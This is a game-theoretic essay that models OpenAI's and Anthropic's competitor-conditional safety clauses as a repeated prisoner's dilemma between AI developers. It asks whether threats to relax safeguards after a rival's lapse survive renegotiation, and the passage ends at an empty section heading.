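# Would AI developers carry out a threat to relax safeguards? Renegotiation-proofness and the size of the threat

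## Safety clauses that depend on rivals, and the game they create

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, each publish a policy on how they will keep those models from causing severe harm. The policies set out safeguards: filters against misuse, security for model weights (the files that hold a trained model), testing and, if necessary, delayed release. Safeguards take time and money, and a company that keeps them while a competitor does not may fall behind. Both companies have therefore included competitor-conditional clauses, which make some of their commitments depend on what rival developers do.

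A clause like this can serve as a threat. Suppose one developer announces that it may lower its safeguards if a rival lapses, meaning that the rival departs from safeguards everyone expected it to keep. The announcement gives the rival a reason not to lapse. If the rival lapses anyway, the first developer can respond with a relaxation, a lowering of its own safeguards, but both companies would then run less safely than before, each exposed to the other's accidents and to harder competition. Both would rather restore restraint. If they can agree to do so, the relaxation never happens, and the announcement won't deter a rival that foresees this.

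In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin asked which punishments would still be carried out if the parties could agree to cancel them after a breach. Little published work applies this question to AI developers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes its clause as a deterrent. Reading the clauses as threats is an inference, and one company's wording supports it better than the other's.

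### A permission and three promises

The plainer clause comes from the 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold when it creates an unprecedented route. OpenAI undertakes to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it undertakes to have them during development too.

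The exception comes under the heading "Marginal risk". OpenAI foresees that another developer might develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. That could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. In such a case OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that a rival has done this.
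2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the same four conditions in shorter form but mentions only a rival's release of a system. The framework's full text also covers development, which outsiders would find much harder to observe.

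The word "could" permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards but does not commit it to doing so, so a rival weighing a lapse has to guess whether OpenAI would respond that way. The permission covers only the capability area concerned, so a rival's lapse over cyberattack would not let OpenAI weaken its protections against biological weapons. Under the fourth condition, OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, even after relaxing them. Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions about safeguards, to which the four conditions do not apply. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards to the leadership, judges whether those for a new model suffice, it takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models.

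Anthropic's policy was stricter before it adopted its clause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version from that May, still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But the policy had always warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers had no similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026.

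Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong mitigations, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it expects to take regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. An appendix sets out three scenarios in which some of Anthropic's conduct depends on its competitors.

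The first two scenarios concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, delaying if necessary. The third scenario is not limited to highly capable models. If a competitor adopts a significantly better mitigation that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic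 will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

In all three promises, Anthropic undertakes to match its rivals' good conduct. It threatens nothing if they behave badly, but a lapse releases it from the promise. The second promise depends on evidence about every relevant competitor, so a lapse by one developer is enough to end it, and what Anthropic would do next is open. It might hold its position. It writes that it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the appendix does not cover, and in an April 2026 note Anthropic (2026) made explicit that it stays free to pause whenever it sees fit. It might also go ahead on the ground that its own models add little to the risk from everyone else's. In that case it has to publish how its models and mitigations compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage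 regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve. A rival that values Anthropic's delays still has something to lose by lapsing, so the promise can deter lapses, but only to the extent that the rival expects Anthropic to go ahead once released.

Both texts appear to be current. Anthropic has revised its policy four times since the February rewrite, and version 3.4, from July, seems to be the latest. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach while publishing a separate document for regulatory purposes. OpenAI announced in August that the framework would change, but *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still applied the April 2025 text to the company's newest model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from later that month, reports that OpenAI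 was still working on a framework for its newer training practices. No new version appears in the list of posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November.

It is harder to establish whether any developer has invoked such a clause. OpenAI would have to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, and no title on that autumn list mentions one. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others move ahead without strong mitigations, had not yet arisen. Neither fact rules out an earlier case or one at another company. Anthropic's own rewrite comes closest to a relaxation on competitive grounds, since it withdrew a commitment that had applied regardless of what others did. But Anthropic acted on a forecast about its rivals, not in response to a lapse by one of them.

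### Two developers, period after period

A small model makes the puzzle exact. Two developers, A and B, each choose a relaxation x in every period, from 0 (full safeguards) to 1 (none). They choose at the same time, and afterwards each sees what the other did. Developer i then earns

u_i = 2 + x_i − 3x_j

where j is the other developer. With full safeguards on both sides each earns 2. By relaxing completely a developer adds 1 to its own payoff and takes 3 from its rival's. The four extreme cases, with A's payoff first, make up the game that Farrell and Maskin used as an example:

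| | B keeps all safeguards | B drops all safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps all safeguards** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A drops all safeguards** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by dropping its safeguards, and the same holds for B. If they play only once, both drop their safeguards and earn 0, whereas each would earn 2 if both kept them. Intermediate choices follow the same pattern. If both relax halfway, each earns 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.

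Now suppose the two developers play this game every period, with no fixed last period. Each weighs later payoffs against present ones using a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff next period counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two periods away counts δ² times as much, and so on. Earning 2 every period forever is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ), which is 20 when δ = 0.9.

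When the game is repeated, each developer can base its behaviour on what has happened so far. A strategy specifies what a developer does after every possible history. Under the strategy known as grim trigger, a developer keeps full safeguards as long as both always have, and drops them permanently after any lapse. Against this strategy, a developer that lapses fully earns 3 once and 0 in every later round. Keeping full safeguards earns 2 every round, which is worth at least as much if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3. A partial lapse earns less than a full one and triggers the same response, so the same condition deters it.

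The threshold of 1/3 is low. If a period lasts three to six months, about the interval between Anthropic's published risk reports, a developer with δ below 1/3 cares less than a third as much about its position next period as about its position now. Ordinary impatience does not push δ that low, but a belief that the race may soon be over could, because δ also reflects the chance that there is no next period.

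The calculation so far assumes that the developers would carry out the threat. The usual test of this assumption is subgame perfection. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no single player gains by departing from it after any history, including histories that never occur while everyone complies. Under a harsher plan than grim trigger, a developer that lapsed would have to keep full safeguards forever while the other dropped all of its own. This plan would also deter a first lapse when δ is at least 1/3. But a lapsed developer that obeyed would earn −1 in every period, and it would earn 0 by relaxing its safeguards too. It would therefore disobey, so the plan fails the test. Grim trigger passes because, once the other side has dropped its safeguards for good, a developer earns −1 by keeping its own and 0 by dropping them, so neither wants to restore safeguards alone.

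Subgame perfection tests only whether one player can gain by changing course alone, and that is its weak point. A continuation is the play that a strategy prescribes from some moment onward, given what has happened so far. Grim trigger has two continuations, restraint for ever if nobody has lapsed and relaxation for ever if somebody has. With δ = 0.9, the first is worth 20 to each developer and the second 0. Subgame perfection allows this, but after a lapse, two developers who can talk would see that both gain by going back to restraint. Farrell and Maskin's weak renegotiation-proofness rules out plans in which one continuation is worse for every player than another.

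The comparison has to hold for both players. A period in which A earns 3 and B earns −1 is worse for B than one in which each earns 2, but better for A, so B would want to cancel the period and A would refuse.

If B expects A to agree to a fresh start, B does better by lapsing once. It gets 3 now and returns to restraint in the next period, for a total of 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, against 20 for never lapsing. The same is true for A. If every lapse is forgiven, nothing either developer does today affects tomorrow, so each period becomes the one-off game again and both end up with 0. Both then lose the restraint they wanted to return to, even though making peace looks sensible after a lapse.

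### What the payoffs stand for

The payoff of 1 that a developer gains by dropping its safeguards is the burden they place on it, minus the protection they give it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some evidence of the size of that burden. In August 2026, after an incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face and early signs that a coming model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. It also estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, with wide variation between workloads.

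The rival's loss of 3 combines two kinds of damage. The first is commercial, since the company that moves faster gains customers and a technical lead. The second is shared danger, since an attack or accident made possible by one company's model can hurt everyone and may turn the public and legislators against the whole industry. OpenAI's remark about baseline risk concerns the second kind. The three-to-one ratio is taken from Farrell and Maskin's example for convenience and is not an estimate. The zero and the minus sign don't mean that a company breaks even or makes a loss. Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, would not change each developer's choices.

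The order of the payoffs matters more, and the evidence for it is uneven. OpenAI's recent public statements fit the assumption that developers prefer mutual restraint to mutual relaxation (2 over 0). At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI has also promised to work with other laboratories on such standards and to argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop. But such statements are easy to make, and a company that hoped to relax its safeguards in secret would also have reason to make them. Anthropic's refusal to follow its own recommendations unilaterally fits the assumption that restraint alone is worse than everyone relaxing (−1 below 0).

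The doubtful step is the assumption that a developer is tempted to relax its safeguards, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2. OpenAI slowed down in August, at what it called "great cost", without making its pause conditional on any rival. Presumably it judged that those safeguards were worth having for its own sake. A developer loses by relaxing safeguards like these, so no threat is needed to keep them in place. The game applies only to safeguards that a developer would drop if it considered only its own interest in the current period. There is no public figure for how large that group is.

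The model omits much else. Its two developers are equals, whereas Anthropic's first promise depends on which company leads. They see each other's safeguards perfectly, whereas OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" a lapse and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. The model also uses a single number to represent many different measures in several capability areas. Finally, either developer in the model can drop all its safeguards without legal consequence. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and a legal minimum would limit how far any developer could relax its safeguards.

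Two of the model's simplifications affect the threat. In the model, a developer's relaxation does the same damage whether or not its rival has already relaxed. Both companies' marginal-risk provisions rest on the reasoning that the second relaxation does less damage, because a dangerous capability that is already available becomes hardly more available when another company supplies it. To the extent that this is right, relaxing in response to a rival's lapse is both easier to excuse and weaker as a punishment. Developers in the model can also restore their safeguards from one period to the next at no cost, but a company cannot restore safeguards on weights it has already published.

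The only players are the two developers, A and B, so "worse for every player" means worse for both of them. An outcome that suits both may still be bad for everyone else, including the people a misused model would hurt. In the game as it stands, the developers never talk to each other, even between a lapse and the start of the next period.

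## The view that the threat is empty, because all would agree to restore restraint

Suppose A and B can talk before every period. Their agreements are not binding, but they can choose a plan at the start and revise it whenever both want to. On the view that threats to relax safeguards are empty, A and B will call off any relaxation that the plan requires after a lapse, because both gain by doing so, and a developer that foresees this will not be deterred from lapsing.

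Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, open with a version of this argument, using the example of grim trigger in a prisoner's dilemma. The punishment hurts the innocent player as well as the guilty one, and Farrell and Maskin find a contradiction in the beliefs behind it. The threat deters cheating only if the players expect cooperation to last as long as nobody cheats, because otherwise they have nothing to lose. But "if players believe that cooperation is sustainable, they will not abjure it" over a single past offence.

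A repeated game usually has many subgame-perfect equilibria, good and bad, and economists commonly assume that the players will pick a good one. The natural reason for assuming this is that the players talk beforehand. But players who can agree on a good outcome before the first period can do so again after a lapse. Anyone who defends a competitor-conditional clause as a deterrent therefore has to suppose that the developers can agree on restraint at the start but not again after one breach.

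Ray's (2006) lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. Two players meet twice. In each round, they earn 4 each if both cooperate fully, 3 each if both cooperate partly, and 1 each if both refuse. If one cooperates partly while the other cooperates fully, the first earns 5 and the other earns 0. In every other mismatch both earn 0. Partial cooperation and refusal need no threat to sustain them, since a player who expects either from the other does best to match it. Full cooperation does need a threat, because a player who expects it from the other can earn 5 instead of 4 by cooperating only partly.

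If the players can't talk between rounds, they can support full cooperation in the first round by planning to cooperate partly in the second if both complied, and to refuse if anyone cheated. A cheater then gains 1 at once and loses 2 a round later, so cheating isn't worthwhile if δ is at least 1/2. If the players can talk between rounds, they will never settle for 1 each when they could have 3 each. Cheating in the first round therefore goes unpunished, so they can't sustain full cooperation and can do no better than 3 each in both rounds.

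This view would fit AI developers well if they faced a similar pattern. Suppose two companies would each find it in their own interest to keep a middle level of safeguards, without any threat, as long as the other did too. Both would prefer that everyone keep a stricter level, but each is tempted to abandon it. A threat to fall below the middle level might protect the stricter one, but after a lapse the companies could settle at the middle level instead of carrying out the threat.

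### A test for threats, and how mutual relaxation fails it

Farrell and Maskin turned the argument into a definition. A subgame-perfect equilibrium has a continuation after each possible history. The equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) if none of these continuations gives every player strictly less than another. The loss has to be strict for every player, because a player who gains nothing from a change has no reason to agree to it. The histories may differ in length, since the game still to come is always the same. For example, players can compare what lies ahead after a lapse in the tenth period with what lay ahead at the start.

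B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray reached the same idea independently and named it internal consistency. Their paper, *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989), appears immediately before Farrell and Maskin's in the first volume of *Games and Economic Behavior*.

The definition still lets past conduct affect what players do next. Without that influence, as Farrell and Maskin point out, no threat would be possible and repetition could not sustain cooperation. Subgame perfection allows more, since a past lapse can lead to an outcome that all the players dislike. In a WRP equilibrium, past conduct can determine which of several continuations follows as long as the players disagree about which is better, but it cannot keep them in one that they would all rather leave.

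In the base model, mutual relaxation fails this test at every level. If both developers relax to the same level r, each earns 2 + r − 3r = 2 − 2r per period. Restraint pays 2, so both lose as soon as r is above 0. With δ = 0.9, restraint from now on is worth 20 to each developer, which the following responses to a lapse all fall short of:

| Response to a full lapse | Worth to each developer when the response begins | Total for the developer that lapsed |
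|---|---|---|
| Both relax to 0.1 for one period, then restore restraint | 19.8 | 20.82 |
| Both relax to 1 for one period, then restore restraint | 18 | 19.2 |
| Both relax to 1 for ever | 0 | 3 |

The last column adds the 3 that B earns in the period of its lapse to 0.9 times the value of the response. A total below 20 means B would have done better to comply. The slight relaxation in the first row is too weak to deter B, even if A could be relied on to carry it out. The other two are strong enough, and a single period of complete relaxation would be sufficient. But when any of the three is due to begin, both developers would gain by returning to restraint immediately. That gain increases with the harshness of the threat and remains above zero however mild the threat is.

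If the two relax by different amounts, both still prefer restraint unless one relaxes at least three times as far as the other. A earns 2 + x_A − 3x_B, which is less than the 2 it earns under restraint whenever x_A is less than 3x_B, and the same holds for B with the letters reversed. For example, if A relaxes to 0.4 while B stays at 0.9, A earns −0.3 and B earns 1.7.

OpenAI's clause has this problem if one reads it as a threat. Its fourth condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival that lapsed, so OpenAI must relax less than the rival. OpenAI then always earns less than the 2 it would earn under restraint. If it relaxes more than a third as far as the rival, the rival also earns less than 2, and both would rather restore restraint. If it relaxes a third as far or less, the rival earns at least 2 and so loses nothing by having lapsed. In the base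 model, no relaxation that the four conditions permit both hurts the rival and is safe from renegotiation. The threshold of a third comes from the model's three-to-one ratio, but OpenAI would have the same problem at any ratio above one to one.

A developer that expects forgiveness gains 1 by lapsing and loses nothing afterwards. Grim trigger deterred a lapse whenever δ was at least 1/3, but if B expects forgiveness, no value of δ is high enough to deter one. The same objection can be raised against *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which includes a threat of mutual racing among the ways two AI firms might hold each other to a safe pace.

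### Whether developers want restraint, and whether they would forgive

The argument holds only if developers would rather return to mutual restraint than relax their safeguards together. The companies and their leaders gave more evidence of this preference in 2026 than in any earlier year, though most of it concerns the pace of development, which only partly overlaps with safeguards.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that help to build their successors, stated that the company expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and there were a way to verify it. The reason it gives for not going first is that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads but would accomplish much less than a joint pause.

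A statement called "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi gives the full text and counts 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that week that pacing AI as models grow more capable was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording.

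The language grew stronger in September. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety bars, in a passage that Sloan (2026) reproduces in *Pacing consensus*. On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed. Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

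This is decent evidence that the leading companies rank a joint slowdown above an unrestrained race, but weaker evidence about what they would do on any given day. The July statement asks for tools, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to a count relayed by thezvi, about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening. A company could also favour a slower race and still resent the cost of its misuse filters.

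The larger gap is between wanting restraint and being willing to forgive a lapse. When a company signs up to a joint slowdown, it compares two futures in which all companies behave alike. If a rival then lapses, the company has to decide whether to resume the agreement with that rival on the old terms, knowing more about the rival than it did before. None of the public statements from June to September addresses that decision.

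The base model leaves out two features of real competition between AI developers, private information and lasting leads. Payoffs in the model are common knowledge, so A learns nothing new about B when B lapses. A real lapse might convince A that B puts more weight on winning than it had let on, and that a second agreement would fare no better. The model also has no lasting lead, so after a lapse A and B face the same game as at the start. Anthropic, however, warns that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". If so, restoring restraint would preserve the rival's advantage, and the injured company might refuse unless the rival first gave something up.

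Anthropic's insistence on verification is also weak evidence that the threat is not empty, since a company that meant to forgive every lapse would have little reason to detect them. In the same essay, Anthropic says the incentive to defect quietly is enormous and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Asking for an adjudicator suggests that Anthropic expects breaches to have consequences. On the other hand, experts told Nolan that laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. That suggests the companies do not trust their own threats to keep one another restrained. The threats may be empty, or they may be sound but hard to act on because the companies can't see each other's lapses.

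### Whether there is anything to return to

The main reply to this view is that B's offer of a fresh start is not credible. B proposes to restore restraint, which is worth 2 per period to each side. But if A waives the relaxation now, B has every reason to expect a waiver next time, and A can expect the same from B. Restraint was never an equilibrium between two developers who forgive every lapse. They end up with 0 per period and could never have earned the 2 that B offers.

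In Ray's two-round example this reply fails, because the players fell back on partial cooperation, which each would choose in the last round without any threat. How well the reply applies to AI developers therefore depends largely on whether there is a level of safeguards that each would keep without any threat. Pachocki's hope for voluntary slowdowns and OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face incident both suggest that some of their caution does not depend on threats. In the base model there is no such level, because a developer left to itself drops all safeguards.

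*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (Pearce, 1987) builds a theory of renegotiation on the same idea. In this theory, players will not switch to a new plan if, after some history, they would want to abandon it and start it again. Grim trigger is such a plan. After a lapse, A and B might wish to restart it with a clean record, but the restarted plan also prescribes permanent relaxation after the next lapse, and they would then wish to restart it again. By Pearce's standard, they therefore cannot credibly restart it even once.

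Pearce therefore allows some punishments that hurt everyone. As Farrell and Maskin describe his theory, he rejects a continuation only if it is worse for all the players than the worst continuation of some other workable plan. A punishment can fail this test by being too severe, but not merely because both sides would like to skip it.

Farrell and Maskin deal with the difficulty differently, by comparing only continuations of the same equilibrium, without asking whether A and B could reach restraint by some other route. Grim trigger prescribes restraint from the first period on, so anyone who proposes it as a way to sustain restraint is claiming that restraint is credible under it. If that claim is true, the developers can go back to restraint after a lapse, and the threat is empty. If it is false, the plan fails before anybody has lapsed. The reply that there is nothing to return to does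 not save grim trigger, because it implies that the claim is false.

Pearce would reject the step that treats restraint after an unpunished lapse as the same as restraint after a clean record. The developers do exactly the same in both cases, but what players expect depends on what has happened and perhaps on the agreement that was in force. His objection holds if waiving one punishment changes what a rival expects next time, and for AI developers it probably would. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment to its safeguards under its clause, but it has not promised to announce a decision to leave them unchanged. A rival that lapsed and saw no response could not tell whether OpenAI had forgiven the lapse or failed to notice it, but either way it would learn that the lapse had gone unpunished.

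Farrell and Maskin's test is easy to pass because it compares a plan's continuations only with one another. Two developers who drop all their safeguards in every period, whatever happens, are playing a WRP equilibrium. It has just one continuation, worth 0 to each, so there is nothing to compare it with. Both developers may see that restraint would be better, but restraint is not part of their plan, so the test does not include it in the comparison. Farrell and Maskin therefore treat passing the test as necessary for a credible plan, but not sufficient. Ray doubts it even as a test of consistency, because players who trust a given set of continuations can sometimes use them as rewards and penalties to support outcomes outside the set that are better for everyone.

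The reply is a stronger objection to the broad form of the view, on which every threat is empty. Anyone who thinks the developers will always restore restraint has to explain why it would then last. In the base model, only a credible response to the next lapse could make it last. Mutual relaxation can't be that response, so it would have to be one that at least one of the two developers would not want to cancel.

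In some games, no punishment can favour the player who imposes it, and there the broad view is right. Farrell and Maskin give the example of stone, paper, scissors in which a winner earns 1, a loser earns 0, and both players lose if they choose the same thing. If a player holds the opponent's best possible payoff down to some level, the punisher's own payoff is also at or below that level. The players can therefore sustain nothing better than the result of playing once. In the base model, by contrast, a developer that drops its safeguards while the other keeps them earns 3, more than it earns under restraint. By Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1, punishing a developer in this way can sustain restraint if the developers are patient enough.

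## The view that the threat is credible if the injured developer gains from it

A and B would agree to cancel mutual relaxation, because both lose by it, but not a penalty that leaves one of them better off. Suppose that after B lapses, B has to restore full safeguards at once while A drops its own for one period, after which both return to restraint. In that period A earns 3 and B earns −1. B would like to skip the penalty but needs A's consent, and A would lose 1 by agreeing and get nothing in return. On this view, a competitor-conditional clause can deter lapses if it includes a one-sided penalty of this kind.

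### What the penalty has to achieve

Farrell and Maskin state the requirements in their Theorem 1. Let v₁ and v₂ be the average payoffs per period that the two players earn as long as nobody cheats. To punish player i, they need a pair of actions aⁱ, one for each player, that meets two conditions:

1. c_i(aⁱ) < v_i, where c_i(aⁱ) is i's cheating payoff. This is the most i can earn in one period by abandoning its part in the punishment while the other player, j, carries on with its own.
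2. g_j(aⁱ) ≥ v_j, where g_j(aⁱ) is what j earns in each period of the punishment.

The first condition keeps the offender from escaping the punishment, and the second keeps the injured player from wanting to call it off. If such a pair exists for each player, and v₁ and v₂ are above what each player could secure alone, then some WRP equilibrium yields those payoffs for every discount factor close enough to 1. The conditions are also nearly necessary, since any WRP equilibrium has to meet them, except that the two sides of the first inequality may be equal.

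In the base model, restraint gives each developer 2. To punish B, A drops all its safeguards while B keeps all of its own. This meets the first condition, because B's cheating payoff is then 0, which is below 2, and the second, because A earns 3, which is above 2. Mutual relaxation meets only the first condition, because B's cheating payoff is again 0 but A also earns 0.

Farrell and Maskin build an equilibrium out of these actions. For A and B, it works like this:

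1. **Normal phase.** Both keep full safeguards for as long as neither lapses.
2. **Punishment phase.** If B lapses, then from the next period B keeps full safeguards and A drops all of its own, for a fixed number of periods.
3. **Restart.** If B relaxes during its punishment, the count begins again.
4. **Reversal.** If A departs from its part in B's punishment, B is off the hook and A's own punishment begins.
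5. **Return.** When the count is complete, both go back to the normal phase. A developer that stays relaxed beyond this point has lapsed and becomes the one to punish.

If both players cheat in the same period, Farrell and Maskin's plan punishes player 2, though the choice of player is arbitrary.

The punishment has to last long enough to wipe out the gain from a lapse, but not so long that B would rather defy it. In the base model one period is enough, and at δ = 0.9 B would accept up to ten. If B faced eleven, it would do better to drop its safeguards for good and earn 0.

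### One period at a discount factor of 0.9

It helps here to convert totals into averages per period by multiplying them by 1 − δ, which is 0.1. Restraint for ever is worth 20 in total, or 2 on average. B's prospects at the start of a one-period penalty average 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7, and A's average 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. The plan has only three continuations:

| Play from now on | A's average | B's average |
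|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 2 | 2 |
| B's penalty, then restraint | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| A's penalty, then restraint | 1.7 | 2.1 |

No row is worse for both developers than another row. When B's penalty is due, B would prefer to move to the first row, but A would lose 0.1 by agreeing. The plan is therefore WRP, as long as neither developer gains by being the only one to depart from it.

Neither developer gains by deviating. If B lapses during restraint, it earns 3 in that period and then faces the penalty, for an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.83, against 2 for complying. If B refuses to serve the penalty and drops its safeguards along with A, it earns 0 in that period and the penalty starts again, for an average of 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53, against 1.7 for obeying. A has no reason to depart from the penalty while it runs, since dropping its safeguards is also A's best choice for the current period.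 If A stayed relaxed afterwards, that would count as a lapse, and A too would average 1.83 rather than 2.

In each of these cases, a developer that departs from the plan gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next period. The penalty therefore works whenever 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. Grim trigger required the same minimum discount factor, so the possibility of renegotiation does not make restraint harder to sustain in the base model.

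In the discussion paper *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Eric van Damme (1986) proved that sufficiently patient players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, using punishments from which the punishing player always profits. This refuted a conjecture by Farrell, who proposed an early form of the renegotiation test in 1983 and expected only the bad outcome of the one-off game to survive it. A reviewer of the published version, van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin acknowledged the correction in a short reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), and confirmed that cooperation survives for exactly the same discount factors as without renegotiation.

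### A stronger test, and games that are less kind to the punisher

Even permanent mutual relaxation is WRP, so Farrell and Maskin define a stronger test. A WRP equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) if none of its continuations is worse for every player than some other WRP equilibrium.

The one-sided penalty passes this test too. When B's penalty begins, A can expect an average of 2.1 and B 1.7. Any plan that raised B's average to 1.8 would leave A with at most about 2.07. No plan possible under the game's payoffs is better for both developers, so they would never both prefer to switch to a rival plan, whether or not that plan is itself credible.

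Farrell and Maskin warn that the prisoner's dilemma is unusual in this respect. A can hold B down to 0, the lowest payoff B can be forced to accept, and still earn 3, whereas any lasting arrangement acceptable to B would give A an average of at most about 2.67. In other games, the punisher gives up more to hurt the offender.

In their example of a Cournot duopoly, two firms decide how much to produce and the market sets the price. The firms can share the full monopoly profit in a WRP equilibrium only if each gets more than a ninth of it, and an SRP equilibrium requires more than a quarter. In their Bertrand duopoly, the firms set prices and all the customers go to the cheaper one. The offender can slightly undercut any price that would give the punishing firm a profit, and take that profit itself. The punisher can avoid this only by choosing its price at random, so that the offender doesn't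 know what to undercut. Even then, each firm needs at least about 0.318 of the joint profit, and no SRP equilibrium exists for discount factors near 1.

The Bertrand result depends on firms being able to cut prices by arbitrarily small amounts. Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*, found that when prices move in fixed steps, the weak test rules out none of the relevant equilibrium outcomes. Complete failure also seems rare. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that in almost every two-player game, patient players have a WRP equilibrium that no other feasible outcome improves on for both. The version of stone, paper, scissors in which no punishment helps the punisher is an exception, but it stops being one if its payoffs change slightly. The theorem does not guarantee that the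 surviving equilibrium divides the gains evenly.

Competition between AI developers could resemble either the prisoner's dilemma or Bertrand's market. If most customers moved to whichever company had a marginally better model, B could respond to A's relaxation by releasing slightly sooner, and take the gain that was meant to reward A for punishing B. The minimum shares also matter, because a firm with a small share of the profits has little to lose, which makes it hard to make cheating worse for it than complying. A one-sided penalty should therefore work better between two leading companies than against one that is far behind and hopes to catch up by cutting corners.

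The original proof of Theorem 1 contains an error. In *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”*, Günther (2017) found that one step relies on the players reaching a payoff by randomising independently, when in some games they could reach it only by coordinating their random choices. Günther gives a corrected proof under the original conditions. A later version by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), published in a journal in 2019, requires slightly stronger conditions. The error affects only payoffs that no single pair of actions yields. It does not affect restraint in the base model, where both developers keep full safeguards in every period and receive (2, 2). The calculations above do not depend on the theorem in any case.

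### Paying instead of relaxing

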